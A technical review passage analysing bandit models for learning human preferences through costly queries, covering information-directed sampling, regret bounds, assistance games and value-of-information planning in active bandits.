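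Their criticism that the game assumes a known environment is correct for the 2016 definition, but it is less persuasive against the wider family that researchers now call assistance games. A game with hidden states can include an unknown φ as a part of the state that never changes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies such games and confirms that earlier analyses had assumed that both players fully observe the state.

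The hidden-utility bandit in *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) already required simultaneous exploration of the environment and human preferences, because the agent initially knows neither what the arms produce nor what the products are worth. Jeon and Van Roy built their model on it, so they go too far when they also write that nobody had previously addressed this problem. Their contribution is a version simple enough for exact Beta updates and proofs about regret.

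Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which a single decision-maker acts on beliefs about a hidden state. Jeon and Van Roy's other criticism is that this framing leads researchers towards planning algorithms that scale badly, whereas bandit rules such as Thompson sampling have versions that work with neural networks. Their own model is formally the same kind of process, with every φ and θ in the hidden state, but they don't try to solve it exactly, and they note that it fails the conditions that make the Gittins index practical.

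Several results have weakened the objection about scale. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the human's full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant reduced a simulated builder's actions from about 200 to 158 per house and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. It also saved real players a significant number of actions.

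These methods have their own requirements. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a good model of how people behave while building. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first efficient learning algorithms with regret guarantees for a repeated version of the game. But their assistant observes the reward after every round, which the two-unknown model rules out. Their guarantee also compares the players' reward with only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most they could have earned together. They prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can improve on that fraction.

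### Does the rate of yeses measure value?

In the office-supplies game, θ is the relative value of a paperclip, and the robot must infer it from what the human makes. The reward in the two-unknown model has the same form, but there θ is also how often a person says yes. Someone who always slightly prefers outcome 1 says yes every time, so the agent concludes that outcome 1 is worth 1 and outcome 0 is worth 0.

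This can lead the agent to choose the wrong arm permanently. Suppose the traveller prefers snow both in a village and at a ski resort, and says so whenever the agent asks. In the village the preference is slight, with snow worth 0.55 and no snow worth 0.45. At the resort the values are 0.95 and 0.05. It snows in the village with probability 0.9 and at the resort with probability 0.8. Both estimates of θ approach 1, so the agent values the village at 0.9 and the resort at 0.8 and keeps booking the village. The true values are 0.54 and 0.77. The traveller loses 0.23 per trip, but the regret calculated from the model is zero, and further questions only make the agent more confident.

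In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same objection to inferring value from choices between a language model's responses. People would nearly always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and they would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, though correcting the medical advice matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only people's choices between responses can always identify the best model overall.

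Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response, which they did for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Models trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the models trained on amounts, since they were trained on the quantity they had to predict. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the gap should have been small if choices had already captured the strength of preferences.

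Strength of preference matters in the two-unknown model because every arm is a gamble between two outcomes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Knowing how the outcomes rank isn't enough to choose between the actions. The paper proposes using response times as a clue to preference strength, since people often answer faster when they have a strong preference. In simulations, this method performed as well as a standard choice-only model while using 61% to 83% as much data. An agent in the two-unknown model can't use response times because it records only yes or no.

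A rate of yeses also depends on how consistently a person answers. Freedman and colleagues take the rate P at which a teacher prefers one item to another and calculate the difference in value as ln(P/(1 − P)) divided by the teacher's rationality. Rationality measures how reliably the teacher picks the better item. A rate of 75% implies a difference of 1.10 if rationality is 1, but only 0.11 if it is 10.

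The method of asking can matter too. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, treat choices between gambles and stated valuations of gambles as two noisy measurements of one stable preference. Under their basic assumptions, if a person chooses one gamble more than half the time, their valuations must also favour it more than half the time, though the two rates can differ. For yes-or-no questions, this suggests trusting the direction of a preference more than its apparent size. But the agent has to compare sizes, because the model gives each arm its own θ. The direction would be enough only if the person felt equally strongly about outcome 1 on every arm, since the agent could then rank the arms by φ.

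The rate of yeses is exactly the right measure of value under one interpretation. Suppose the traveller's mood varies, and they want snow at a resort on 70% of weekends and no snow on the other 30%, always equally strongly. If the weather is independent of their mood, the formula gives the probability that they get what they want. The same holds for a large group of equally affected people if each query goes to a random member. Jeon and Van Roy use a similar device in their proofs, replacing the reward with a 1 whenever a random outcome matches a random answer.

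They write that they make no claim about whether the reward function is reasonable beyond this problem, and they use it only to illustrate the difficulty of exploring two unknowns at once. The objection therefore doesn't affect their mathematics, but it limits what the results imply about real preferences.

The formula also requires the values of an arm's two outcomes to add up to 1, so no arm can be good in both cases. A traveller who would love Rome with or without snow has no preference about the weather there, so the model values Rome at 0.5. Jeon and Van Roy's general definition allows other reward functions, so a modeller could add a separate unknown for how much the person likes each destination.

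### The remaining assumptions

The model assumes that all feedback comes from one person. Suppose a couple share the travel agent, and one always wants snow at a resort while the other never does. If they alternate answers, the estimate of θ approaches 0.5, and the agent treats the weather there as irrelevant. That is correct for the couple's average reward, but the estimate doesn't show that the two would be happier with separate trips.

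Preferences must also be stable. Changes are particularly hard to detect here because outcomes carry no information about θ. An agent that has mostly stopped asking to save query costs can keep booking ski trips long after the person has given up skiing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preference change from round to round, but their assistant can notice a fall in its reward.

Answers must be honest, meaning that the chance of a yes equals θ. If the true θ is 0.4 but the person changes a quarter of their noes to yeses to be polite, the rate of yeses rises to 0.55. After enough answers, the agent starts to seek the outcome the person likes less.

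Every query has a reward of −1, regardless of how hard the question is or how many came before it. Someone also has to decide how a minute of a person's time compares with a disappointing weekend. Jeon and Van Roy say only that it is sensible for queries to have negative rewards, and they chose −1 for this version.

Because the agent learns nothing about one arm from another, it must ask about each arm separately. With a hundred arms, asking about each one once gives a total reward of −100, while taking arms at random for the same hundred rounds would give about 50. The agent gives up about 150 in expected reward, and each of its estimates of θ is still based on a single answer.

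## Choosing questions by regret per unit of information

An agent in the two-unknown model has to ask some questions, because it can't tell from outcomes alone which arm is better, but every question causes a larger loss than the worst pull. Jeon and Van Roy compare several rules for deciding when to ask and reject any rule whose average loss per round doesn't shrink towards zero. Most of the familiar rules fail this test. Some keep the agent asking long after the answers have stopped being useful, and others make it stop learning too early.

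### Asking on a schedule

If the agent asks one question every hundred rounds forever, its regret grows by at least 10 per thousand rounds, however much it already knows, because each question adds at least 1. Jeon and Van Roy prove more generally that if the agent has at least a δ chance of asking a question in every block of τ rounds, regret after T rounds is at least δT/τ.

Constant random exploration has the same flaw. With 16 arms and uniform priors, the best arm's average reward is about 0.80, so a random pull loses about 0.30 and a question loses about 1.80. An agent that spends 5% of its rounds choosing at random among the 16 arms and 16 questions loses about 53 per thousand rounds on exploration alone, and this rate never falls.

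Linear regret is not always a good reason to reject a schedule in practice. Asking one question every ten thousand rounds adds less than 0.0002 regret per round. Asking at this rate would also help if the person's tastes changed, which the model assumes they don't.

Explore-then-commit limits exploration to a fixed number of rounds. In Jeon and Van Roy's version, the agent spends those rounds on whichever action has the highest information gain, so it tries all arms and queries about equally often. After that, it always takes the arm that looks best. They prove that its regret still grows at least in proportion to the number of actions plus the total number of rounds, because any fixed amount of exploration leaves some chance of settling on the wrong arm.

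A small case shows the size of the loss. Suppose there are two arms and the agent knows that both always produce outcome 1, so each arm's reward is simply θ. If it asks n questions about each arm and then commits, its average loss in every later round is exactly

1 / (6(n + 1))

With one question per arm, the agent picks the worse arm a third of the time and loses 1/12 per round on average. With a hundred questions per arm, it loses only 0.00165 per round, but that adds up to 1,650 over a million rounds. The theorem applies to exploration of a fixed length. An agent that knows the number of rounds in advance can explore longer when there are more of them.

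Jeon and Van Roy care about this rule because they think companies follow it when training language models, gathering human feedback before release without explicitly weighing its cost and then deploying the model without further exploration.

### Why Thompson sampling never asks

Thompson sampling takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. Even the worst arm gives more reward than asking a question, so the agent never asks. Its belief about every θ stays at Beta(1, 1), and it keeps learning about φ without benefit.

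Without answers, every pull has an expected reward of one half, so in each round the agent loses the best arm's reward minus one half. This loss averages 5/54, or about 0.093, with two arms and about 0.30 with sixteen.

Jeon and Van Roy also conclude that regret is linear, using the lemma that Thompson sampling picks arms uniformly at random in every round. The lemma holds with two arms but can fail with three. Suppose the agent has learned that three arms have outcome probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 1. The first arm is worth 0.5 whatever the person likes, and the others are worth θ₂ and θ₃. The first arm is best only if θ₂ and θ₃ are both below 0.5, which has probability 1/4. Thompson sampling therefore picks the three arms with probabilities 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. Their expected rewards are equal, but an arm whose reward is more uncertain is more likely to be the best. The error doesn't affect the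 theorem, since every rule that never asks has the same expected loss.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which take the action with the highest plausible reward, fail for the same reason. Russo and Van Roy described the general weakness in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, which introduced the method that Jeon and Van Roy recommend. In one of their examples, exactly one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Another action always gives one half or less, but the amount identifies which of the K actions gives 1. Thompson sampling never takes this revealing action because it can't be the best, so it tries the others one by one. With K = 100, it makes 49.5 wrong guesses on average. If an agent takes the revealing action first, its total regret is less than 1.

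### Regret per unit of information

Information-directed sampling (IDS) gives each action two numbers: its expected regret in the current round, d, and its information gain, g. The agent then chooses the action probabilities that minimise

(average d)² / (average g)

The information ratio compares the agent's expected regret, d, with the information it expects to gain, g. A low ratio means that the agent either incurs little regret or learns a lot relative to the regret it incurs. Asking a question has a high d, but it can still be part of the best mix of actions if its g is high enough. Thompson sampling does not take g into account, so a high g cannot lead it to select a question.

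The ratio needs a convention for actions that yield no information. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* sets it to infinity for such actions when regret is positive, and to zero when regret is zero. An agent that follows this convention can settle on an action it knows to be optimal, but it can't settle on an uninformative action that loses reward as long as some other action is informative.

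Russo and Van Roy proved that minimising over all possible action probabilities is a convex problem and that some mix of at most two actions is always optimal, so the agent can check every pair and keep the best. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) uses the same search for a different kind of bandit problem. If no action is informative, its agent takes the one with the lowest expected regret.

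For a pull with values d₁ and g₁ and a question with higher values d₂ and g₂, setting the derivative of the ratio to zero gives the best probability of asking:

q = d₁/(d₂ − d₁) − 2g₁/(g₂ − g₁)

If this is negative, the agent doesn't ask. The question enters the mix when

g₂/g₁ > 1 + 2(d₂ − d₁)/d₁

The formula for q also limits the extra regret from asking. On average, this extra regret is q(d₂ − d₁), which can't exceed d₁, the expected regret from pulling the arm. As the agent becomes surer of its best arm, d₁ falls and the agent asks less often.

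### When the first question comes

Take two arms that have produced outcome 1 on every pull so far, and suppose the agent has asked nothing. To begin with, treat φ as exactly 1. The rewards are then θ₁ and θ₂, both uniform. The larger of them averages 2/3 and a pull averages 1/2, so d₁ = 1/6. A question has d₂ = 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 and a gain of ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. The condition becomes

g₂/g₁ > 1 + 2 × (3/2)/(1/6) = 19

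The agent starts asking once another pull would give it less than 0.193/19 = 0.0102 nats of information. After n pulls that all gave outcome 1, the belief about φ is Beta(n + 1, 1), and the next pull gives about 0.423/(n + 2) nats. This falls below the threshold at the 40th pull of each arm. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about φ lowers d₁ slightly, to 0.159, so the agent starts asking at 42 pulls instead. Until then it alternates between the arms.

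The following table uses the more careful calculation and assumes that outcomes keep coming up 1 and that the agent has still not asked.

| Pulls of each arm | Gain from another pull (nats) | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.0096 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.0081 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 0.0068 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.0041 | 6.5% |
| Limit | 0 | 11.1% |

The probability starts so low that the agent has only about an even chance of asking any questions by the 60th pull of each arm.

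The ratio for pulling alone rises as the pulls become less informative, and the ratio for asking alone is 14.4. If the agent had to commit to one action in each round, it would not ask until the 217th pull of each arm, when pulling first has the higher ratio. If it can randomise, a small chance of asking is attractive much earlier because it adds a lot to the average gain and only a little to the average regret.

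The first answer then makes the agent delay its next question. If the person says yes about the first arm, that arm's expected reward rises to 2/3. The expected reward of the better arm is now 3/4, so another pull of the first arm has an expected regret of only 1/12. The agent asks about the second arm only once a question is 41 times as informative as another pull of the first, which happens after roughly 90 pulls of the first arm. After a no, the agent switches to the second arm and asks about it after roughly 80 pulls.

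When the agent starts asking also depends on the number of arms and the penalty for each question. With sixteen arms that always produce outcome 1, an uninformed pull loses more, and the agent starts asking after about 16 pulls of each arm, or 256 in total. If the penalty were 10 instead of 1, an agent with two arms would wait for about 276 pulls of each.

None of these formulas includes the number of rounds left, so an agent with ninety rounds in total could ask a question in one of the last few, when it will hardly have time to use the answer.

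### Information about what?

Jeon and Van Roy count information about every φ and θ, whereas Russo and Van Roy's original version counts only information about which arm is best. This greatly changes the agent's behaviour in the two-unknown model.

Most of the 42-pull delay comes from the broader definition. After thirty outcomes of 1, another pull helps the agent judge whether φ is 0.95 or 0.98. That counts as information, although it barely affects which arm the agent should choose. Under the narrower definition, with two arms and no answers, a pull gives no information, because each arm is best with probability 1/2 whatever the outcomes have been. An answer about an arm that always produces outcome 1 gives 0.057 nats of information, because a yes raises that arm's chance of being best from 1/2 to 2/3. With g₁ = 0, the second term of the formula for q disappears, and the agent asks in one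 round out of nine from the start.

Russo and Van Roy warn against giving up reward for irrelevant information. In their example, a shop can show a customer any selection from n products, and the customer picks a favourite and leaves a review. Showing everything is always optimal. But an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for information about the customer's tastes may remove the favourite to discover the second choice, then remove that to discover the third, and so on. Jeon and Van Roy's agent instead divides regret by information. This avoids the problem here, because showing everything has zero regret and therefore a ratio of zero. It works less reliably when the agent is unsure which action is best, as in the 42 pulls.

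But the narrow definition can give no guidance in the first round. With two arms and uniform beliefs about everything, the agent can't learn which arm is better from a single observation, because it needs both an outcome and an answer. Every action therefore has an infinite ratio. If the agent falls back on the lowest expected regret, it pulls an arm. From the second round on, an answer about that arm is informative, and the agent asks with a probability of about 6%. Counting information about all the parameters avoids this problem, since every pull and every answer then has some value.

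The broad definition also takes much less computation. It needs only the digamma formula for each action, while the narrow one needs numerical integrals whose computing time grows with the square of the number of arms. Jeon and Van Roy did not test the narrow version, so their results don't show which definition leads to less lost reward in this model.

### The regret bound

Jeon and Van Roy prove that the expected regret of IDS after T rounds is at most

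√(33 ln(4T)) · (AT)^(3/4)

A is the number of arms plus the number of queries, so sixteen arms and sixteen queries give A = 32. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which none of the earlier rules achieves.

The proof starts from the definition of the ratio. If a round's ratio is Γ and its information gain is g, its expected regret is √(Γg). Adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

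regret ≤ √(sum of expected ratios) · √(total information gained)

This holds for any rule, so two bounds are enough to finish the proof.

The first bound is on the total information that T rounds can provide. Jeon and Van Roy round each probability to a fine grid and show that the information gained is at most A ln(4T). Adding the upper bounds for single observations is simpler and gives a bound less than half as large, because each action can contribute at most ½ ln(T + 1) nats.

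The second bound is on the ratios. IDS has the lowest possible ratio in every situation, so any other rule's ratio is an upper limit for it. Jeon and Van Roy use a repaired form of Thompson sampling, which draws an arm in the usual way and then takes that arm with probability 1 − ε or asks about it with probability ε. Its regret has two parts:

- **Choosing among arms.** This loss can be large only if the arm's outcome and the person's answer would together be informative. The repaired rule obtains each of them with probability at least ε (for ε up to one half), so this part adds at most A/ε to the ratio in each round, or AT/ε in total.
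- **Asking.** A question loses at most 2, so this part averages at most 2ε per round. Since observations become less informative as they accumulate, it adds up to 32ε²T² over all the rounds.

The general theorem in their appendix is therefore, for ε up to one half,

regret ≤ √(AT/ε + 32ε²T²) · √(A ln(4T))

The remaining step is to choose ε, which appears only in the proof and not in IDS itself. Jeon and Van Roy set it to (A/T)^(1/2) and replace ε² with the larger ε in the second term, which leads to the power 3/4. Their own theorem gives a better result. With ε = (A/T)^(1/3), both terms under the first root have the order A^(2/3) · T^(4/3), and regret is at most

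√(33 ln(4T)) · A^(5/6) · T^(2/3)

The best choice is a quarter of that ε, which also reduces the constant from 33 to 6. No agent can lose more than 2 per round. With 32 actions, the published bound falls below that level only after about 1.1 billion rounds, while the version with T^(2/3) and the smaller constant does so after about 600,000.

The bound improves on explore-then-commit mainly in how regret grows with T. Jeon and Van Roy also stress that the bound grows more slowly than A, unlike the regret of explore-then-commit, but this is a smaller advantage than it sounds. When there are at least as many rounds as actions, (AT)^(3/4) is at least A^(3/2), which is more than A. With fewer rounds than actions, regret can't exceed 2T under any rule.

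The repaired Thompson sampling has the same guarantee as IDS when it runs on its own, because the inequality that links regret to the ratio holds for any rule. The theorem therefore does not show that IDS is better. The advantage of IDS is that it needs no ε and no advance knowledge of T.

For ordinary bandits, where each pull shows its own reward, Russo and Van Roy prove a regret bound of √(½ · A · H · T), where A is the number of arms and H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which arm is best, which is at most ln A. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that IDS can also achieve regret of order √(AT) in the two-unknown model. They support this with simulations but do not prove it.

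### The simulations

The simulations used sixteen arms and ten random instances, with every φ and θ drawn from the uniform prior. Jeon and Van Roy compared IDS with explore-then-commit agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, enough to try each of the 32 actions 100 or 500 times.

They plotted cumulative regret against rounds on log-log axes, so the slope of a curve gives the power of T. The slope for IDS settled close to 1/2, so its regret grew roughly like √T. Both explore-then-commit agents had a slope of 1 while exploring, and their slope rose towards 1 again later because they had picked the wrong arm in some instances.

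Most of the gap comes from losses during exploration. By the averages given earlier, an explore-then-commit agent that spends half of its exploration rounds on questions loses about 1.05 per exploration round. The total is about 3,400 for the shorter exploration phase and 16,900 for the longer one.

The losses after committing are much smaller. A slope of 1 shows that an agent keeps losing at a constant rate, but not how high the rate is. After 500 outcomes and 500 answers, the estimated reward of an arm with φ = θ = 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.015. An arm chosen by mistake is therefore likely to be worse than the best arm by a few hundredths at most.

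The experiment shows convincingly that IDS wastes far less than an agent that tries everything equally often. It is weaker evidence of how IDS compares with a well-designed alternative, because Jeon and Van Roy did not fit the exploration lengths to a particular horizon or include the repaired Thompson sampling from their own proof. Ten instances are also few for measuring occasional errors.

IDS has also done well in the ordinary problem. Russo and Van Roy simulated ten arms with uniform priors for a thousand rounds. IDS had an average regret of 18.0, the lowest of seven algorithms, and Thompson sampling was among the closest to it. A standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm had an average regret of 130.7.

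### One step ahead

IDS accounts for only the information from the next observation. Whether that is enough depends on the problem and on what the agent measures when it looks ahead.

The knowledge-gradient rule also looks one step ahead, but it values an observation by how much it would improve the agent's next decision. Russo and Van Roy show how this can fail when one arm is known to succeed half the time and another succeeds with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. If the agent gives the better possibility a chance of 1/4 or less, a single success can't make the uncertain arm look better than the known one. The rule therefore assigns no value to trying the uncertain arm, and the agent never tries it. An IDS agent still tries it with some probability, because an observation reduces uncertainty about which arm is best even when it doesn't change the next decision. In the ten-arm simulation,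 the knowledge-gradient rule's regret was below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs and above 159 in the worst tenth.

The best possible policy is usually too hard to compute, so we don't usually know how close IDS comes to it. In *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025) chose problems small enough to solve. Their agent has two coins, knows that the world is in one of two states, and discounts future reward.

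In the symmetric version, one coin wins with probability p and the other with 1 − p, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Both coins are equally informative, so IDS takes the one that looks better, which is the optimal policy. If the agent starts with no idea which coin is better, its total regret approaches 1/(2(2p − 1)) as the horizon grows. This limit is 1.25 for p = 0.7 and 5 for p = 0.55.

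IDS does worse when one coin is fair and the agent knows it. The agent then learns nothing by tossing the fair coin, but may earn less reward by tossing the other. The optimal agent sometimes keeps testing the uncertain coin even when it expects more reward from the fair one. Standard IDS is too greedy and stops testing the uncertain coin too soon.

Hirling and colleagues therefore vary the weight on information. Their rules range from a purely greedy one, through standard IDS, to one that minimises regret, rather than squared regret, per unit of information. This last rule was closer to optimal in most of their problems. With one fair coin, its regret grew logarithmically with the horizon, the same order as the optimum. But it could explore too much, particularly with long horizons, and no single weight was best everywhere.

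The fair coin resembles a familiar arm whose pulls have become uninformative, and the uncertain coin resembles a question. If the comparison holds, standard IDS probably asks too late in the two-unknown model. In the example with two arms that always produce outcome 1, dropping the square would make the agent first ask after about 20 pulls of each arm instead of about 40, and it would then ask with probability 1. Nobody has compared either rule with the optimal policy for that model.

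Changing the weight doesn't help when an observation is valuable only because of what it makes possible later. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) studies agents that only have to identify the best arm and lose no reward along the way. The one-step rule here takes the action with the highest information gain about the best arm. In one example, an arm is known to be bad but reveals the best arm once the agent has tried it twice. The first try has zero information gain, so the agent never makes it. It works through the other arms instead, and the number of observations it needs grows with the number of arms.

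In another example, the agent knows the position of one special arm, which reveals the position of a second, and the second reveals the best arm. Following this chain takes two observations, but the first rules out only one candidate for the best arm. With ten arms, that first observation is worth 0.12 nats, while observing a random untried arm is worth at least 0.23, since it might be the second link. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano prove that with seven or more arms, the one-step rule needs more observations than necessary when the agent must be very sure of its answer.

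They instead train a neural network to explore, using reinforcement learning on many problems of the same kind. They reward it for identifying the right answer with few observations, so it can discover that an uninformative step helps later. In tests with ten actions, one to nine of which formed a chain, the trained network needed fewer observations than the one-step rule. However, the designer must supply a large set of similar problems for training, while an IDS agent needs only a prior.

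## What a paid observation is worth over the rounds that remain

Information-directed sampling does not account for how many rounds are left. An agent that knows this number can directly calculate an answer's value of information, which is the extra reward the agent expects from making better choices, added up over the remaining rounds. The agent should pay for an answer, or a series of answers, when this value exceeds the cost.

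### The active bandit

Krueger, Evans and colleagues took this approach in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016), using a model they call the active multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K arms and decides whether to pay a query cost c. It receives the arm's reward either way, but sees the reward only if it pays. The agent knows T and c in advance.

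Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which two treatments are cheap but a doctor's assessment of each patient costs £5,000. The assessment doesn't affect whether the patient recovers. Suppose the treatments look almost equal after 200 patients. The researchers can't use a standard bandit rule to decide whether another assessment is worth the money, because the rule doesn't include the price.

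Later work extends the idea to problems with many states. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent can no longer see its rewards, but the task hasn't changed and its actions still earn them. In one of the test environments in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can pay to see its current reward.

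In the active bandit, unlike the two-unknown model, a query accompanies a pull instead of replacing it, and an agent that doesn't query learns nothing. Krueger and colleagues use the second difference to show that the best strategy is to query from the start for some number of rounds, which may depend on the answers, and then never again. An agent that skips a query begins the next round with the same beliefs and one round fewer in which to use an answer, so a query that isn't worth its cost now can't become worth it later.

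When c = 0, the problem is an ordinary bandit. When c is much larger than the differences between the arms, the reward lost while exploring hardly matters, and the agent mainly needs to find a good arm with few observations. It may even do best to rely on its prior and never pay for an observation.

### Why one observation can be worth nothing

Suppose the agent knows that one arm has an average reward of 0.7. It has never tried the other arm, and its belief about that arm's average reward is Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.5. Seeing a reward costs 2, and pulling the unknown arm gives up 0.2 in expected reward, so the first observation costs 2.2 in total.

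The unknown arm's mean falls to 0.333 after a failure and rises to 0.667 after a success, so it stays below the known arm's 0.7 in both cases. A single observation is worth nothing on its own because it can't change the agent's choice, and a one-step rule such as the knowledge gradient would never pay for it, however many rounds remain. Yet the unknown arm has a 30% chance of being better than 0.7, and an agent that knew its true value would earn 0.045 more per round on average.

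Two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the mean to 0.75. So consider a plan to observe the unknown arm once, return to the known arm after a failure, and observe again after a success. The second observation costs 2 plus 0.033 in expected reward, and the agent needs it half the time:

expected cost = 2.2 + ½ × 2.033 = 3.217

expected gain per later round = ⅓ × (0.75 − 0.7) = 1/60

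The plan breaks even when 193 rounds remain afterwards. Adding a third observation after two successes lowers this threshold. The agent would pull the unknown arm at that point anyway, so the observation's only cost is the fee of 2. A failure would lower the mean to 0.6, and the agent would return to the known arm. With this addition, the plan is worthwhile if at least 155 rounds remain after the third observation, or 158 in total. Adding more observations doesn't lower the threshold further.

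The next table shows the gain when the agent fixes the number of observations in advance, before subtracting any costs.

| Observations of the unknown arm | Gain per later round | Added by the last observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.0267 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 0.0286 | 0.0019 |
| Unlimited | 0.0450 | |

Information gain, by contrast, is highest for the first observation.

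*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces the general point to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. Each choice is best for a range of beliefs, and information too weak to move the agent out of its current range has no value. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found the odd consequence that an agent with many identical alternatives and a limited number of measurements often does better to ignore some alternatives completely than to spread its measurements evenly.

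### Exact planning over counts

An exact planner compares all possible plans. Let W be the reward, net of query costs, that the agent expects from its last r rounds if it acts optimally. Write mᵢ for the posterior mean of arm i and M for the highest of these means. Then

W(beliefs, r) = max{ r · M, maxᵢ [ mᵢ − c + mᵢ · W(beliefs after a 1 on arm i, r − 1) + (1 − mᵢ) · W(beliefs after a 0 on arm i, r − 1) ] }

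The first option is to stop paying and take the best-looking arm in every remaining round. Each of the other options is to pay to observe one more reward. W is zero when no rounds are left, and the planner uses dynamic programming to work backwards from there.

Beta posteriors make this possible because the agent's belief is just two counts per arm. But the number of possible combinations of counts grows like T^(2K) for K arms and T rounds. Two arms and 40 rounds give 135,751 combinations, which a laptop can handle easily. Two arms and 10,000 rounds give about 4 × 10¹⁴, and six arms over the same number of rounds give about 2 × 10³⁹. The two-unknown model needs four counts per arm, so two arms and 100 rounds give about 350 billion.

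The Gittins index avoids this growth in ordinary discounted bandits. Krueger and colleagues point out that no such index can exist here, citing an example from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014). An agent has to choose one of three options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. Before choosing, the agent can learn the exact value of option 1, option 2 or both, paying 0.2 for each.

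If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should look at option 1 first, which gives an expected total of 1.05, against 1.0125 for starting with option 2. If option 3 is worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, which gives 1.2, against 1.1375 for starting with option 1. The order reverses even though options 1 and 2 are unchanged, so an index that scores each option separately can't give the right order in both cases.

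Hay and colleagues also proved results that limit the planner's work. Whenever the one-step rule makes an observation, the optimal policy does too, so the one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. For a single choice between a known arm worth λ and an untried one with a uniform prior, the optimal policy never makes more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 observations. The same argument works for the active bandit if c is divided by the number of rounds left. In the example above, with a thousand rounds left, the limit is 102 observations. The average number is at most 22.5, because perfect knowledge would be worth 45 in total and each query costs 2.

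The "blinkered" policy is a compromise between one-step and exact planning. It considers any number of further observations but assumes they will all be of the same arm, so its computing time grows only linearly with the number of arms. In tests with 25 arms, it had clearly lower regret than the other policies. The one-step rule stopped improving as observations became cheaper, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

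### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues wanted a rule that needs almost no computation but still looks further than one observation ahead. Their mind-changing cost heuristic keeps paying as long as

c · m < α · L

Here m is the estimated number of consecutive queries another arm would need to catch up with the current favourite. L is the regret the agent expects if it commits to the favourite for the remaining rounds, and α is a constant that the designer must set. An ordinary bandit rule picks the arms until the inequality fails, and the agent then commits to the favourite.

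For an arm with N observations whose mean is d below the favourite's, the estimated number of further observations needed is 2((N + 1)d)², rounded up. An arm that trails by 0.1 after 20 observations would need 9 more. After 80 observations it would need 132 more, because each new observation changes the mean less when there is already more data.

In the example with the known arm, the formula gives m = 1, although a single observation can't change the agent's choice. L is 0.045 per remaining round, so the agent would start paying if it had at least 45 rounds with α = 1, but only if it had at least 445 with α = 0.1. The exact threshold is 158 rounds, so the choice of α matters a lot in small problems.

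The tests used yes-or-no rewards and 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. The alternatives included a version of the knowledge gradient that looks several observations ahead, a rule that queries in round t with probability 1/t, and a rule that stops querying once only one arm appears worth pulling. The heuristic never quite beat the best of them, but it was less sensitive to the query cost. The last two alternatives ignore the cost and sometimes did badly as a result.

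Krueger and colleagues also tried six arms, the best with a success rate of 0.7 and the next with 0.5, at a query cost of 2. The heuristic had slightly lower regret than a rule that stops after a preset number of queries. It was also much less sensitive to α than the other rule was to its stopping time. This is the best argument for the heuristic, since a designer rarely knows the right stopping time in advance.

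### Planning by simulation

Schulze and Evans tried to get closer to the exact plan without visiting every combination of counts. Their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search. It draws possible success rates from the posterior, simulates the remaining rounds with and without queries, and averages the results for each possible first step. As the number of simulations grows, its choices converge to the optimal ones.

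An existing planner of this type, BAMCP, almost never paid for a query when it had 30 rounds. It estimated the later part of each simulation with a simple learner that was trained on real observations and ignored simulated answers. If one arm succeeded ten times out of ten in a simulation, the learner was just as likely to pick the other arm next. Simulated queries therefore looked useless, so the planner rarely made real ones, and the learner got almost no data.

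In BAMCP++, Schulze and Evans changed the algorithm so that the learner also trains on simulated answers and the planner averages several simulations before choosing which branches to explore. They tested it with 200,000 simulations on two arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, using Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors, a query cost of 0.5 and up to 40 rounds. With more than 15 rounds, it earned about as much as an agent that always takes the better arm and pays for three queries.

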